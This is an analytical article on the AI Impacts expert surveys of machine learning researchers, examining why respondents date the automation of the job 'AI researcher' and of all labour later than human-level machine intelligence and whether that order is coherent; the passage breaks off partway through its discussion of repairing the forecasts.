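# Expert survey evidence on whether AI research is automated before human-level AI

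## What the surveys asked, and of whom

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which machine learning researchers estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it three times, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly the same questions about timing in each round.

In 2016 the combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task within 45 years, but the even-chance date for the occupation "AI researcher" was decades later. The two later rounds produced the same order. This is puzzling because AI research consists of tasks (reading papers, writing code, running experiments, deciding what to try next), so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to do it. AI that can do AI research might speed up its own improvement, and a lot depends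 on whether that starts before or after machines match humans at everything else.

Whether the researchers really contradicted themselves depends on what exactly they answered, and on whether the same people answered both questions.

### The wording

The first question is about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". It tells respondents to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The second instruction appears only with the HLMI question.

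The second question replaces tasks with occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exception for cases like jury service. "Full automation of labor", or FAOL, is reached when this holds for all occupations, so that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task". The AI researcher question applies the same test to a single job, which AI Impacts did not define further. Respondents saw the words "AI researcher" in a row of a table and had to decide whether the job meant only running experiments or also choosing a research agenda, supervising students and winning grants.

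Both definitions end with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Suppose a machine could operate on patients better and more cheaply than any surgeon, but hospitals kept employing surgeons for another thirty years because patients preferred them or the law required it. Under these definitions, surgery became automatable at the start of those thirty years. Regulation, habit and slow purchasing should therefore not affect any of the dates.

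The task questions are much more concrete. Each describes one piece of work, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish. The 2016 and 2022 surveys each had 32 tasks, and AI Impacts added seven for 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives the full descriptions. One of the new tasks comes close to AI research itself. The machine gets a one-sentence research question in machine learning and must carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human help.

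These tasks have their own definition of "feasible". A task counts as feasible once one of the "best resourced labs" could get a machine to do it within a year, even if no lab has built the system or would choose to. Cost doesn't matter, so a machine-written paper that cost a million dollars to produce would still count, whereas an automated AI researcher has to be cheaper than the human one. How well the machine must perform depends on the task's description. The paper, for example, has to be accepted at a conference, but it doesn't have to be better than the best human authors' work. A task therefore has to meet a stricter test under the HLMI definition than in the task questions.

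### The respondents

All three rounds went to people who had recently published at leading machine learning or AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round. The 2022 figures below come from AI Impacts' results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the 2023 figures come from the journal report.

| Round | Authors published at | Contacted | Answered | Response rate |
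|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to only a random half of the eligible authors, because another survey team was using the other half. The 2023 count of people contacted excludes 1,607 email addresses that failed.

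The 2016 team offered a financial reward of unstated size. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how AI Impacts tested payment before the full survey, offering $50 to one of two random groups of 1,003 addresses and nothing to the other. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered may be mostly those with strong views about AI. The organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitations vague. The 2023 emails described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but they also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out more. Afterwards, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as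 among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Of these gaps, the shortage of industry researchers seems to matter most for a question about automating AI research, since companies build most of the leading systems. Most of the traits that Grace and colleagues checked had no statistically significant link to answers about HLMI, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so their slight under-representation probably makes the combined date a little too late. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. This is some evidence that the sample wasn't mostly enthusiasts, but it also means that most respondents weren't experts on HLMI timing.

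Respondents in 2023 could skip almost any question, and on average 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it. The AI researcher question, in one of its two answer formats, was skipped most often, with 90.3% answering, and the reason is unknown. The skips can't have changed the median very much. Even if everyone who skipped the question would have answered "never", the true median would be at about the 55th percentile of the answers given.

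### Two ways to give a date

Each respondent in these surveys gave three points on a cumulative probability curve rather than a single year. The curve shows the chance that the event will have happened by each future date. It never falls, because the chance of HLMI by 2050 includes the chance of HLMI by 2040.

Take an invented respondent, Ruth, who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 8 years, a 50% chance within 25 and a 90% chance within 58. A curve that fits her views is

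F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/15) · e^(−t/15),

where t is the number of years from now and F(t) is the probability that HLMI exists by then. (It belongs to the gamma family, the type of curve that AI Impacts fits to everybody's answers.)

In the fixed-probabilities format, Ruth is given the three probabilities and supplies the years, writing 8, 25 and 58. In the fixed-years format, she is given the years, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40, and supplies the probabilities. Using the same curve, she writes 14%, 38% and 75%. Real respondents give later dates in the fixed-years format, although the format should make no difference because both sets of answers are points on one curve.

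Ruth never states an even-chance date in the fixed-years format. Researchers have to estimate it from a curve fitted to her answers, which is easy because 50% falls between two of them. If a respondent answers 0%, 1% and 10%, the estimate depends much more on the shape of the curve, because 50% is above all three answers.

A random half of the respondents got each format, and in 2023 everyone kept the same one for the whole survey. The years themselves vary a little. For occupations and tasks they are 10, 20 and 50. The 40 in the HLMI question began as a typing error in 2016, and AI Impacts kept it in later rounds so that the results would stay comparable. (The 2017 paper lists the years as 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither version in the questionnaire.)

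Before analyzing the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers from 206 people who had given an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. This removed contradictions within a single question. Checking for contradictions between answers about HLMI and "AI researcher" would require people who had answered both questions. Answers of "never" were kept and entered as 100 million years.

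### Whether anyone answered both questions

The AI researcher question never appears by itself. It belongs to a block that runs in a fixed order:

1. Truck driver
2. Surgeon
3. Retail salesperson
4. AI researcher
5. An existing occupation, written in by the respondent, that will be among the last to become automatable
6. Full automation of labor

Each item requires three numbers, so a respondent has entered fifteen before seeing the definition of FAOL. The HLMI question requires three numbers in total and includes no examples of jobs.

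The questionnaires strongly suggest that each respondent got either the HLMI question or the occupation block. In the 2016 printout, the HLMI question and both versions of the occupation block, which differ in answer format, are labelled "1 of 7", and the next topic is "2 of 7". The questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the same numbering, and the survey software lists its occupation blocks as "HLMI via jobs", as if they were another route to the same forecast. The labels aren't conclusive, because AI Impacts warns that the 2016 printout is missing part of the randomisation logic.

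The organisers' descriptions explain most of how the questions were divided among participants. In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues write that most participants got the HLMI question while "a subset" got the FAOL question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the HLMI question as standing on its own and the occupation questions as always being asked together. For 2023, AI Impacts states explicitly that it put the HLMI question to some participants and the FAOL question to others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, also describes a random split between blocks of questions, with larger groups for the questions the researchers thought more important. The counts are consistent with this split, since the 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL add up to less than the 2,778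 people who took part.

A few exceptions are possible. In 2022, people who had taken the 2016 survey, or a separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, received a slightly longer questionnaire that repeated the questions they had seen before. Someone who had answered the occupation block in 2016 and a question about human-level AI in 2019 might have been asked both in 2022, though AI Impacts does not report any such case. A researcher who took part in two rounds could also have answered one question in the first and the other in the second, but their views might have changed in the year or more between rounds.

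People in the occupation group did see the definition of HLMI later, because other questions repeat it. In 2023, for instance, everyone had to judge how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity. But those questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and don't ask when.

Apart from those possible exceptions, no respondent gave one date for "every task" and a later one for "AI researcher" in the same survey. The puzzling order comes from comparing two groups. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so both should hold much the same mix of opinions, and it would be hard to explain a gap of decades by pessimists happening to get the occupation questions. We can't tell from this design how one person would answer both questions on the same page. Some might notice the conflict and change a date, and others might defend the order by explaining that they meant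 something different by "task".

Other answers from the same person can also be compared. Everyone who completed the occupation block estimated dates for the automation of "AI researcher" and for the full automation of labor, a few lines apart. Each respondent to the task questions also got four tasks at random. If the 2023 software assigned the 39 tasks evenly and independently of the first block, about 80 of the 774 people in the occupation group also estimated when AI could write a publishable machine learning paper.

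## When surveyed researchers expect AI research and mathematics to be automated

Most of the survey evidence that AI research will be automated late comes from one question, the fourth in the occupation block. The simplest form of this evidence is the raw medians that AI Impacts published after the 2016 round. A raw median is the middle answer to one question, before any curve fitting. In the table below, the years come from respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, and the percentages come from those given the fixed-years format.

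| 2016 raw medians | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Written-in last occupation | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
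| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

Surveyed researchers give "AI researcher" a 50% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years, ten years later than HLMI. It is the only one of the four named jobs that comes later than HLMI at the 50% point. The gap is also ten years at the 10% point, but there is no gap at the 90% point.

The difference looks larger in the fixed-years format. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years, but gave the automation of AI researchers only a 1% chance. Even within 50 years, by 2066, the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people.

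A ten-year gap is small given how rough the answers are. Nearly all the medians are round numbers, which suggests that many people treated 40 and 50 as neighbouring choices. The samples were also small. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so each median in the occupation rows is based on roughly fifty answers.

Rounding is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the even-chance dates are 40 and 90 years away. AI Impacts pointed out that the chances within 20 years differ by a factor of a thousand (10% against 0.01%). That factor probably exaggerates the disagreement, since someone who writes 0.01% may mean "practically no chance" and could as easily have written 0.1%. Even so, a 10% chance is very different from practically none.

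The answers about occupations also contain a smaller oddity. The median respondent gave 100 years for the written-in last occupation to become automatable, but 90 years for all occupations, which include that one. Both questions went to the same people, so some must have contradicted themselves or skipped one.

### The combined dates in three rounds

Grace and colleagues combined the two formats into one forecast for each event by averaging all the respondents' fitted curves. Their journal report gives the years in which these forecasts reach 10% and 50% probability.

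| | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

(Other versions of two of these dates are in circulation. The main text of the journal report has 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 round, and AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues put the second difference down to small changes in their code and better data cleaning.)

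The gap recurs in every round, even as the samples grew from 97 to 774 for FAOL and from 259 to 1,714 for HLMI, so the 2016 result was not a fluke of a small sample. The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by one year, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. In the next round, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was slightly smaller in years in 2023 than in 2016, but larger relative to the time remaining. FAOL was forecast to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 (122 years against 45) and 3.9 times as far away in 2023 (93 years against 24).

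The raw medians from the 2023 survey show the same pattern, so the gap between HLMI and FAOL isn't a product of the curve-fitting. Adamczewski (2024) reports them in a reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years and of FAOL in 70. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance.

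Respondents disagreed widely within each group. The middle 70% of estimates for when the chance would reach 50% ran from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. An answer of 20 years was therefore typical for HLMI but near the early end of the range for FAOL.

The surveys also contain a third, indirect estimate. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then assumed that pace would continue. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant pace probably gives too late a date for their areas. But an area can be as narrow as speech recognition, where human-level performance is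 much easier than beating people at every task, so the 19-year projection only weakly supports the HLMI date.

Articles that quote a date from the survey usually give only the earlier of its two headline dates, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

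### The combined date for "AI researcher"

In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues reported the 2016 survey's combined forecasts for occupations by the region where respondents took their first degree. Each forecast is the number of years from 2016 until a 50% chance of automation.

| Years from 2016 | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
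| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| FAOL | 131 | 169 | 104 |

All three dates for "AI researcher" are far later than the raw median of 50 years, partly because the combined forecast includes the later answers from the fixed-years format. The gap between HLMI and the automation of AI researchers, which was ten years in the raw medians, is also much larger. North Americans expected HLMI in 74 years and the automation of AI researchers about 50 years after that. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and the automation of AI researchers 79 years after that.

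People who had studied in Asia gave the earliest dates for everything except "AI researcher", where Europeans were earliest by almost three decades. With 97 people spread over several regions, each figure rests on at most a few dozen answers, so the order of the regions may well be due to chance. The Asian figures also have AI researchers becoming automatable five years after all occupations do, which repeats the oddity in the raw medians.

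For the two later rounds, Grace and colleagues plotted the combined date for "AI researcher" on a chart but did not print the year. Adamczewski also shows it only as a curve. The 2023 chart lists events in order of date, and "AI researcher" falls between a mathematics task dated 2050 and FAOL, dated 2116. The exact year could be calculated from the anonymised answers, which are public.

The same chart shows that by 2023 "AI researcher" was no longer the only named job forecast to be automated after HLMI. In the 2016 round, the combined forecast for surgeons was 2053, eight years before HLMI. By 2023 the HLMI forecast had moved earlier, to 2047, and the surgeon forecast came after it. This is a reason to doubt that the inconsistency comes from something special about AI research, such as researchers overrating the difficulty of their own job.

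### The fall between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for automating the job of "AI researcher" became much earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds. AI Impacts summarised the change as "a quarter of a century earlier". The journal report has a more careful estimate, which uses only the fixed-probabilities format and compares trimmed means, which leave out a share of the highest and lowest answers. Without trimming, a few answers of "never" (entered as 100 million years) would dominate the average.

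| Event | Expected wait for a 50% chance shortened by | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Written-in last occupation | 31.7 years | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Publishable theorems | −0.1 years | −7.4 to 7.2 |
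| Putnam competition | 2.9 years | −4.9 to 10.8 |

The fall of about 22 years for "AI researcher" is the largest for any named occupation, but its interval is wide and overlaps slightly with the interval for surgeons.

The most obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. The venues added in 2023 can't explain much of the change. Grace and colleagues compared researchers who published there with those from the two original conferences, and the dates by which the two groups gave "AI researcher" a 50% chance of being automated differed by only 0.4 years.

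Distant dates can also move earlier by more years. In the combined forecasts, the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI moved 13, but the remaining wait shrank by a little over a third in both cases. The fall for "AI researcher" might be the same proportional change applied to a long wait, but it's hard to tell without printed dates for 2022 and 2023.

Over the whole period since 2016, the combined date for automating "AI researcher", the respondents' own profession, moved earlier, while the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons all moved later.

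### Mathematics

None of the three survey rounds asked when the occupation "mathematician" would become automatable, so the surveys have no date for mathematicians to compare with the one for AI researchers. Any such date quoted from them must come from a question about a task rather than the occupation.

Three of the tasks are mathematical. The easiest is to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose problems have known solutions. The second is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The machine must also come up with the theorems. The third, which AI Impacts added in 2023, is to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input.

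In 2016, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems within 43 years, according to Grace and colleagues. By 2023, this had fallen to 22 years, or 2045. The same forecast for solving a long-unsolved math problem, a task added in 2023, was 27 years, or 2050. Respondents expected these to be the last of all 39 tasks that AI would master, just after writing a publishable machine learning paper, at 19 years. Grace and colleagues list six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years in the 2023 survey. The Putnam competition isn't among them, so respondents expected AI to match its best entrants within a decade.

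It's unclear how reliable the fall from 43 to 22 years is. Some tasks had as few as 24 respondents in 2016, compared with around 250 in 2023, so the earlier figure could easily be off by several years. Almost none of the fall seems to have happened between 2022 and 2023, when the expected wait for publishable theorems stayed the same in the fixed-probabilities format. So the events that brought the expected date for automating AI researchers' work forward by two decades hardly changed expectations for research mathematics. That's surprising if respondents thought of both as the same kind of creative intellectual work.

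The forecast for publishable theorems also stayed close to the one for HLMI, falling two years earlier in both 2016 (43 years away, against 45 for HLMI) and 2023 (22 against 24). Respondents seem to have expected research mathematics to be one of the last things machines would learn to do.

The unsolved problem is an exception to this pattern, with a date three years after HLMI's. This reversal is easier to defend than the one for AI researchers, because machines could be better than every human mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that no human has solved. The difference is also small enough that it might not appear if the survey were repeated.

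### The jobs respondents expected to go last

Mathematics also enters through the last occupations that respondents wrote in themselves. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the categories of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. These were the five most common:

| O*NET category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 91 |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 77 |
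| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 39 |

The top category covers much more than mathematicians, despite its name. It also includes statisticians, actuaries, data scientists, software developers, programmers, network administrators and computer scientists who do research. An answer of "AI researcher" would most naturally go there too. A professor of mathematics, however, would count as a teacher in O*NET and could have ended up in a different category. Grace and colleagues don't break the 91 answers down any further, so the number of respondents who had mathematicians in mind could be anywhere from a handful to most of them.

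The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents wrote in their occupation immediately after giving dates for "AI researcher", which could have made them think of computing jobs. Or they might have avoided repeating a job the survey had just mentioned, in which case the count for this category is too low.

The first two categories in the table together account for 168 of the 312 answers, and both contain many research jobs. This fits the late date for "AI researcher" and suggests that respondents expected scientific work in general to take a long time to automate. The two results match only loosely, because the categories also include programmers and laboratory technicians, and because the question asked for one job that would be among the last automated, without asking respondents to compare it with other jobs.

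### The unpublished 2024 round

AI Impacts has also run a fourth round of the survey, but its results have not been published. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that this round took place in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

Newer ESPAI results don't seem to have appeared since that FAQ, which was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April review of forecasting methods, still used the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI. The most recent ESPAI dates are therefore from October 2023 and are now more than three years old.

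## Why the reported order contradicts the survey's own definitions

Under the definitions that respondents read, HLMI can't arrive before machines are able to do the job of an AI researcher. The argument has three premises:

1. The work of an occupation consists of tasks.
2. HLMI exists only when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. Machines that can do every task in an occupation better and more cheaply than people can also do the occupation better and more cheaply.

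Once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, every occupation is fully automatable, which is what full automation of labor (FAOL) means. FAOL therefore comes no later than HLMI. Because "AI researcher" is an occupation, AI research becomes automatable no later than FAOL, and so no later than HLMI.

HLMI cannot arrive before AI research is automated, however difficult that research is. If AI research were the hardest thing people do, and machines mastered it fifty years after everything else, people would still do some work better during those fifty years, so HLMI would not have arrived. A respondent who thinks AI research won't be automated until 2100 must therefore date HLMI to 2100 or later.

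If anything, FAOL could come first under the survey's wording. FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job, while HLMI requires that machines "can" do each task, which suggests that the machines already exist. AI Impacts wrote on its results page for the 2016 survey that HLMI is "logically required" to come after FAOL.

### From one person's beliefs to a group's

In terms of probabilities, for every future date t,

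P(AI researcher by t) ≥ P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

If HLMI arrives by 2050, machines can do every job by 2050, so FAOL by 2050 is at least as probable as HLMI by 2050. This follows from coherence, the requirement that an event's probability never exceed that of anything it implies. To be coherent, Ruth, the invented respondent who gave HLMI a 38% chance within 20 years, would have to give FAOL at least 38% over the same period, and "AI researcher" at least as much as FAOL.

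Different people were asked about HLMI and the occupations, so we can only test the inequality on groups. The combined forecast for any date is the mean of the respondents' probabilities. If each person's probability for FAOL is at least as high as their probability for HLMI, the mean for FAOL is also at least as high. The average curve for FAOL then never falls below the one for HLMI, so it can't reach 50% later.

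The same argument holds for medians. Suppose the median answer for HLMI is 10%, so at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. If their answers are coherent, those respondents would also give FAOL 10% or more, and the median for FAOL would be at least 10%.

Both arguments apply to one set of people answering both questions. But AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so each group's average or median estimates the one the whole population would have given. The inequality should therefore hold between the groups too, apart from sampling error.

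AI Impacts reasons the same way about another part of the survey. In 2023 it gave three groups different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One version covered the risk from AI in general, another the risk within 100 years, and the third the risk from humans being unable to control AI. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts argues that if each group puts the risk in its version at 5% or more, the whole population must put the general risk at 5% or more, because the general risk includes the narrower ones.

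These versions also show how well respondents keep to such an inequality on a subject other than jobs. According to the AI Impacts results page for 2023, the mean answer was 16.2% for the general risk and 14.4% for the risk within 100 years, which is the right order. But the mean for the risk from loss of control was 19.4%, higher than for the general risk, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. So respondents broke the rule there too, but only by about three percentage points.

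### Checking the 2016 answers

The raw medians give the cleanest check of the inequality, because curve-fitting can't have affected them. For 20 years ahead, the median answers in 2016 were 1% for "AI researcher", 0.01% for FAOL and 10% for HLMI. The first two are in the right order, but both should be at least 10%. The "AI researcher" median is a tenth of that minimum, and the FAOL median is a thousandth of it.

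The other medians from AI Impacts give much the same result:

| 2016 median | AI researcher | FAOL | HLMI | AI researcher no later than FAOL? | FAOL no later than HLMI? | AI researcher no later than HLMI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 1% | Yes (tie) | No | No |
| Chance within 20 years | 1% | 0.01% | 10% | Yes | No | No |
| Chance within 50 years | 10% | 3% | At least 30% | Yes | No | No |
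| Years until 10% chance | 25 | 50 | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| Years until 50% chance | 50 | 90 | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Years until 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 100 | Yes | No | Yes (tie) |

(The last HLMI percentage is the median for 40 years, and the chance within 50 years can't be lower.)

The comparison that always passes uses two answers from the same people, while the comparisons with HLMI, which nearly always fail, use answers from different people.

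### Whether "task" means something smaller

Anyone defending the reported order has to either reject one of the premises about tasks and occupations or show that the two groups made their forecasts under different conditions.

The simplest defence of the reported order is that respondents took "task" to mean something short and self-contained, such as fixing a bug or labelling an image. Machines might beat people at every such task and still be unable to run a two-year research project. HLMI, as these respondents understood it, could then come before automated AI researchers.

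Many respondents may well have read the question this way, but that reading doesn't match how the survey uses the word "task". Its tasks include writing a bestselling novel, building a website that handles payments, and carrying out a machine learning study. In the definition of FAOL, "carry out the task" refers to a whole occupation. If an occupation is itself a task, HLMI covers it directly, without any need to divide the job into parts.

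Respondents who read "task" narrowly aren't contradicting themselves, but they haven't given a date for HLMI as AI Impacts defined it. Their date is for a weaker kind of AI, and some weaker definitions do allow the reported order. If this explains the order, the 2047 date is not a forecast of machines that can do everything.

### Whether a job is more than its tasks

Another worry is that a job requires more than doing each of its tasks well. Imagine a research project with 50 steps, in which any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A machine gets each step right 99% of the time, and a human 98% of the time. The machine is better at every step, but if it repairs none of its mistakes, only 0.99^50, or about 61%, of its projects succeed. If the human repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the human's error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of the human's projects succeed.

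The machine in this example is better than the human at all fifty steps but worse at the project as a whole. It isn't HLMI, because noticing and repairing mistakes is also part of a researcher's work, and the human is better at it. The work also includes choosing the next experiment, remembering why the last one failed, and giving up on a bad idea. If people are still better at any of these, machines can't yet do every task better. The definition also requires the machines to be "unaided", so a human supervisor can't supply the missing skill.

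The same argument applies to cost. Machines might do each step cheaply but be expensive to coordinate. In that case, coordination is a task that people still do more cheaply.

The argument fails if abilities like these don't count as tasks. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". But if these abilities aren't tasks, "every task" must leave out some kind of work that people are paid to do, and it's hard to see what that would be.

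### Whether respondents expected a disruption

Because only the HLMI group had to assume undisrupted science, their answers are conditional probabilities, while the occupation answers include futures in which a war or some other disaster stops research. This is a real difference, and it weakens the inequality. If U is the event that science continues undisrupted, coherence requires only that

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(U) × P(HLMI by t, given U).

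With the 2016 medians for 20 years ahead, this becomes 0.01% ≥ P(U) × 10%, so P(U) can be at most 0.1%. Respondents would have to be 99.9% sure of a major disruption to science within 20 years. For "AI researcher", the same calculation gives 1% ≥ P(U) × 10%, so they would have to be at least 90% sure. The raw medians from 2023 were 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI, which would require them to be at least 93% sure. (These calculations treat the medians as one person's beliefs, so they are only approximate.)

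The rest of the occupation block makes such pessimism hard to believe. The same 2016 group gave truck drivers a 75% chance of becoming automatable within 20 years and retail salespeople a 60% chance. People who were nearly certain that science was about to break down would probably not have given such high probabilities. The missing instruction might explain a small part of the gap, but can't explain most of it.

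### Robots and adoption

Grace and colleagues mention two other possible misreadings, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Or they may have dated FAOL to when employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

Either misreading could make forecasts for FAOL much later than those for HLMI. Plumbing and nursing need capable robots, and employers can take decades to change how they work. But neither misreading explains well why respondents put "AI researcher" after HLMI. Most AI research happens on computers, so slow progress in robotics wouldn't hold it back for long. AI companies would also have the motive and the skills to quickly adopt a machine that did their research better and more cheaply.

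The late dates for FAOL and "AI researcher" may need separate explanations, because one that works for all jobs together can fail for AI researchers in particular.

### What the survey's authors make of the gap

The organisers have become more cautious over the years about how closely the definitions are linked. In 2016 AI Impacts considered the order a matter of logic, and in the 2017 paper Grace and colleagues called FAOL a "logically similar question" to HLMI. When they reported the 2023 results, they called the gap "surprising" and wrote that achieving HLMI "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close".

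They don't claim to know the cause. They write that, to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the difference would seem to be a framing effect from how AI Impacts asked the question. They also note that the occupation group had to think through specific jobs first, which may have changed their answers for psychological reasons. In the journal report, Grace and colleagues drop the suggestions about robots and adoption and write instead that participants may "tend to think of these as less closely connected".

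The earlier, stricter view seems right about the definitions as written, while the later caution makes more sense as a description of how respondents may have understood them.

Grace and colleagues removed individual answers in which the probabilities fell, calling this "logically impossible". The conflict between HLMI and FAOL does not come from any individual answer they could remove, so they publish both dates. They also treat large framing effects as evidence that even the averaged answers to a question may not be accurate, and the AI Impacts *FAQ* lists inconsistent predictions first among the survey's limitations.

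### Three ways to repair the forecasts

To get a coherent set of forecasts, we have to change at least some of the answers. One option is to trust the HLMI date and move the occupations earlier. Another is to trust the occupation dates and move HLMI later. The third is to meet somewhere in between. The 2016 medians for 20 years ahead show what each would involve:

| Repair | AI researcher | FAOL | HLMI |
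|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Trust the HLMI answer | At least 10% | At least 10% | 10% |
| Trust the occupation answers | 1% | 0.01% | At most 0.01% |
| Meet at the ordinary average | At least 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Meet at the geometric mean | 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If we trust the HLMI answer, the chance of automating AI research within 20 years rises at least tenfold. In the 2023 forecasts, FAOL and "AI researcher" would both have to reach a 50% chance by 2047. If we trust the occupation answers instead, HLMI doesn't reach a 50% chance until 2116 or later, and the date for "AI researcher" stays the same, some time before FAOL.

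A compromise between 10% and 0.01% depends on how we average them. The ordinary average is about 5%, so the 1% for "AI researcher" is too low. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is about 0.3%, which is consistent with the 1%. For 2023, Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. If that date applies to both events, AI research becomes automatable by 2073 at the latest.

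There are reasons to favour either set of answers, though none guarantees accuracy. The HLMI date is based on more responses and has moved less between rounds. But the respondents know the job of an AI researcher first-hand, and the question about automating that job is less abstract than one about every task.

All of these repairs put AI research no later than HLMI, but none establishes how much earlier it comes. If we trust the HLMI answer, AI research could become automatable at the same time as everything else or twenty years earlier. If we trust the occupation answers, the two median dates are decades apart, but we then have only an earliest date for HLMI, not a latest one.

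Even a pair of coherent medians wouldn't give us the typical lead. Take three invented researchers:

| | AI research automatable in | HLMI in | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| Researcher B | 20 years | 60 years | 40 years |
| Researcher C | 60 years | 70 years | 10 years |

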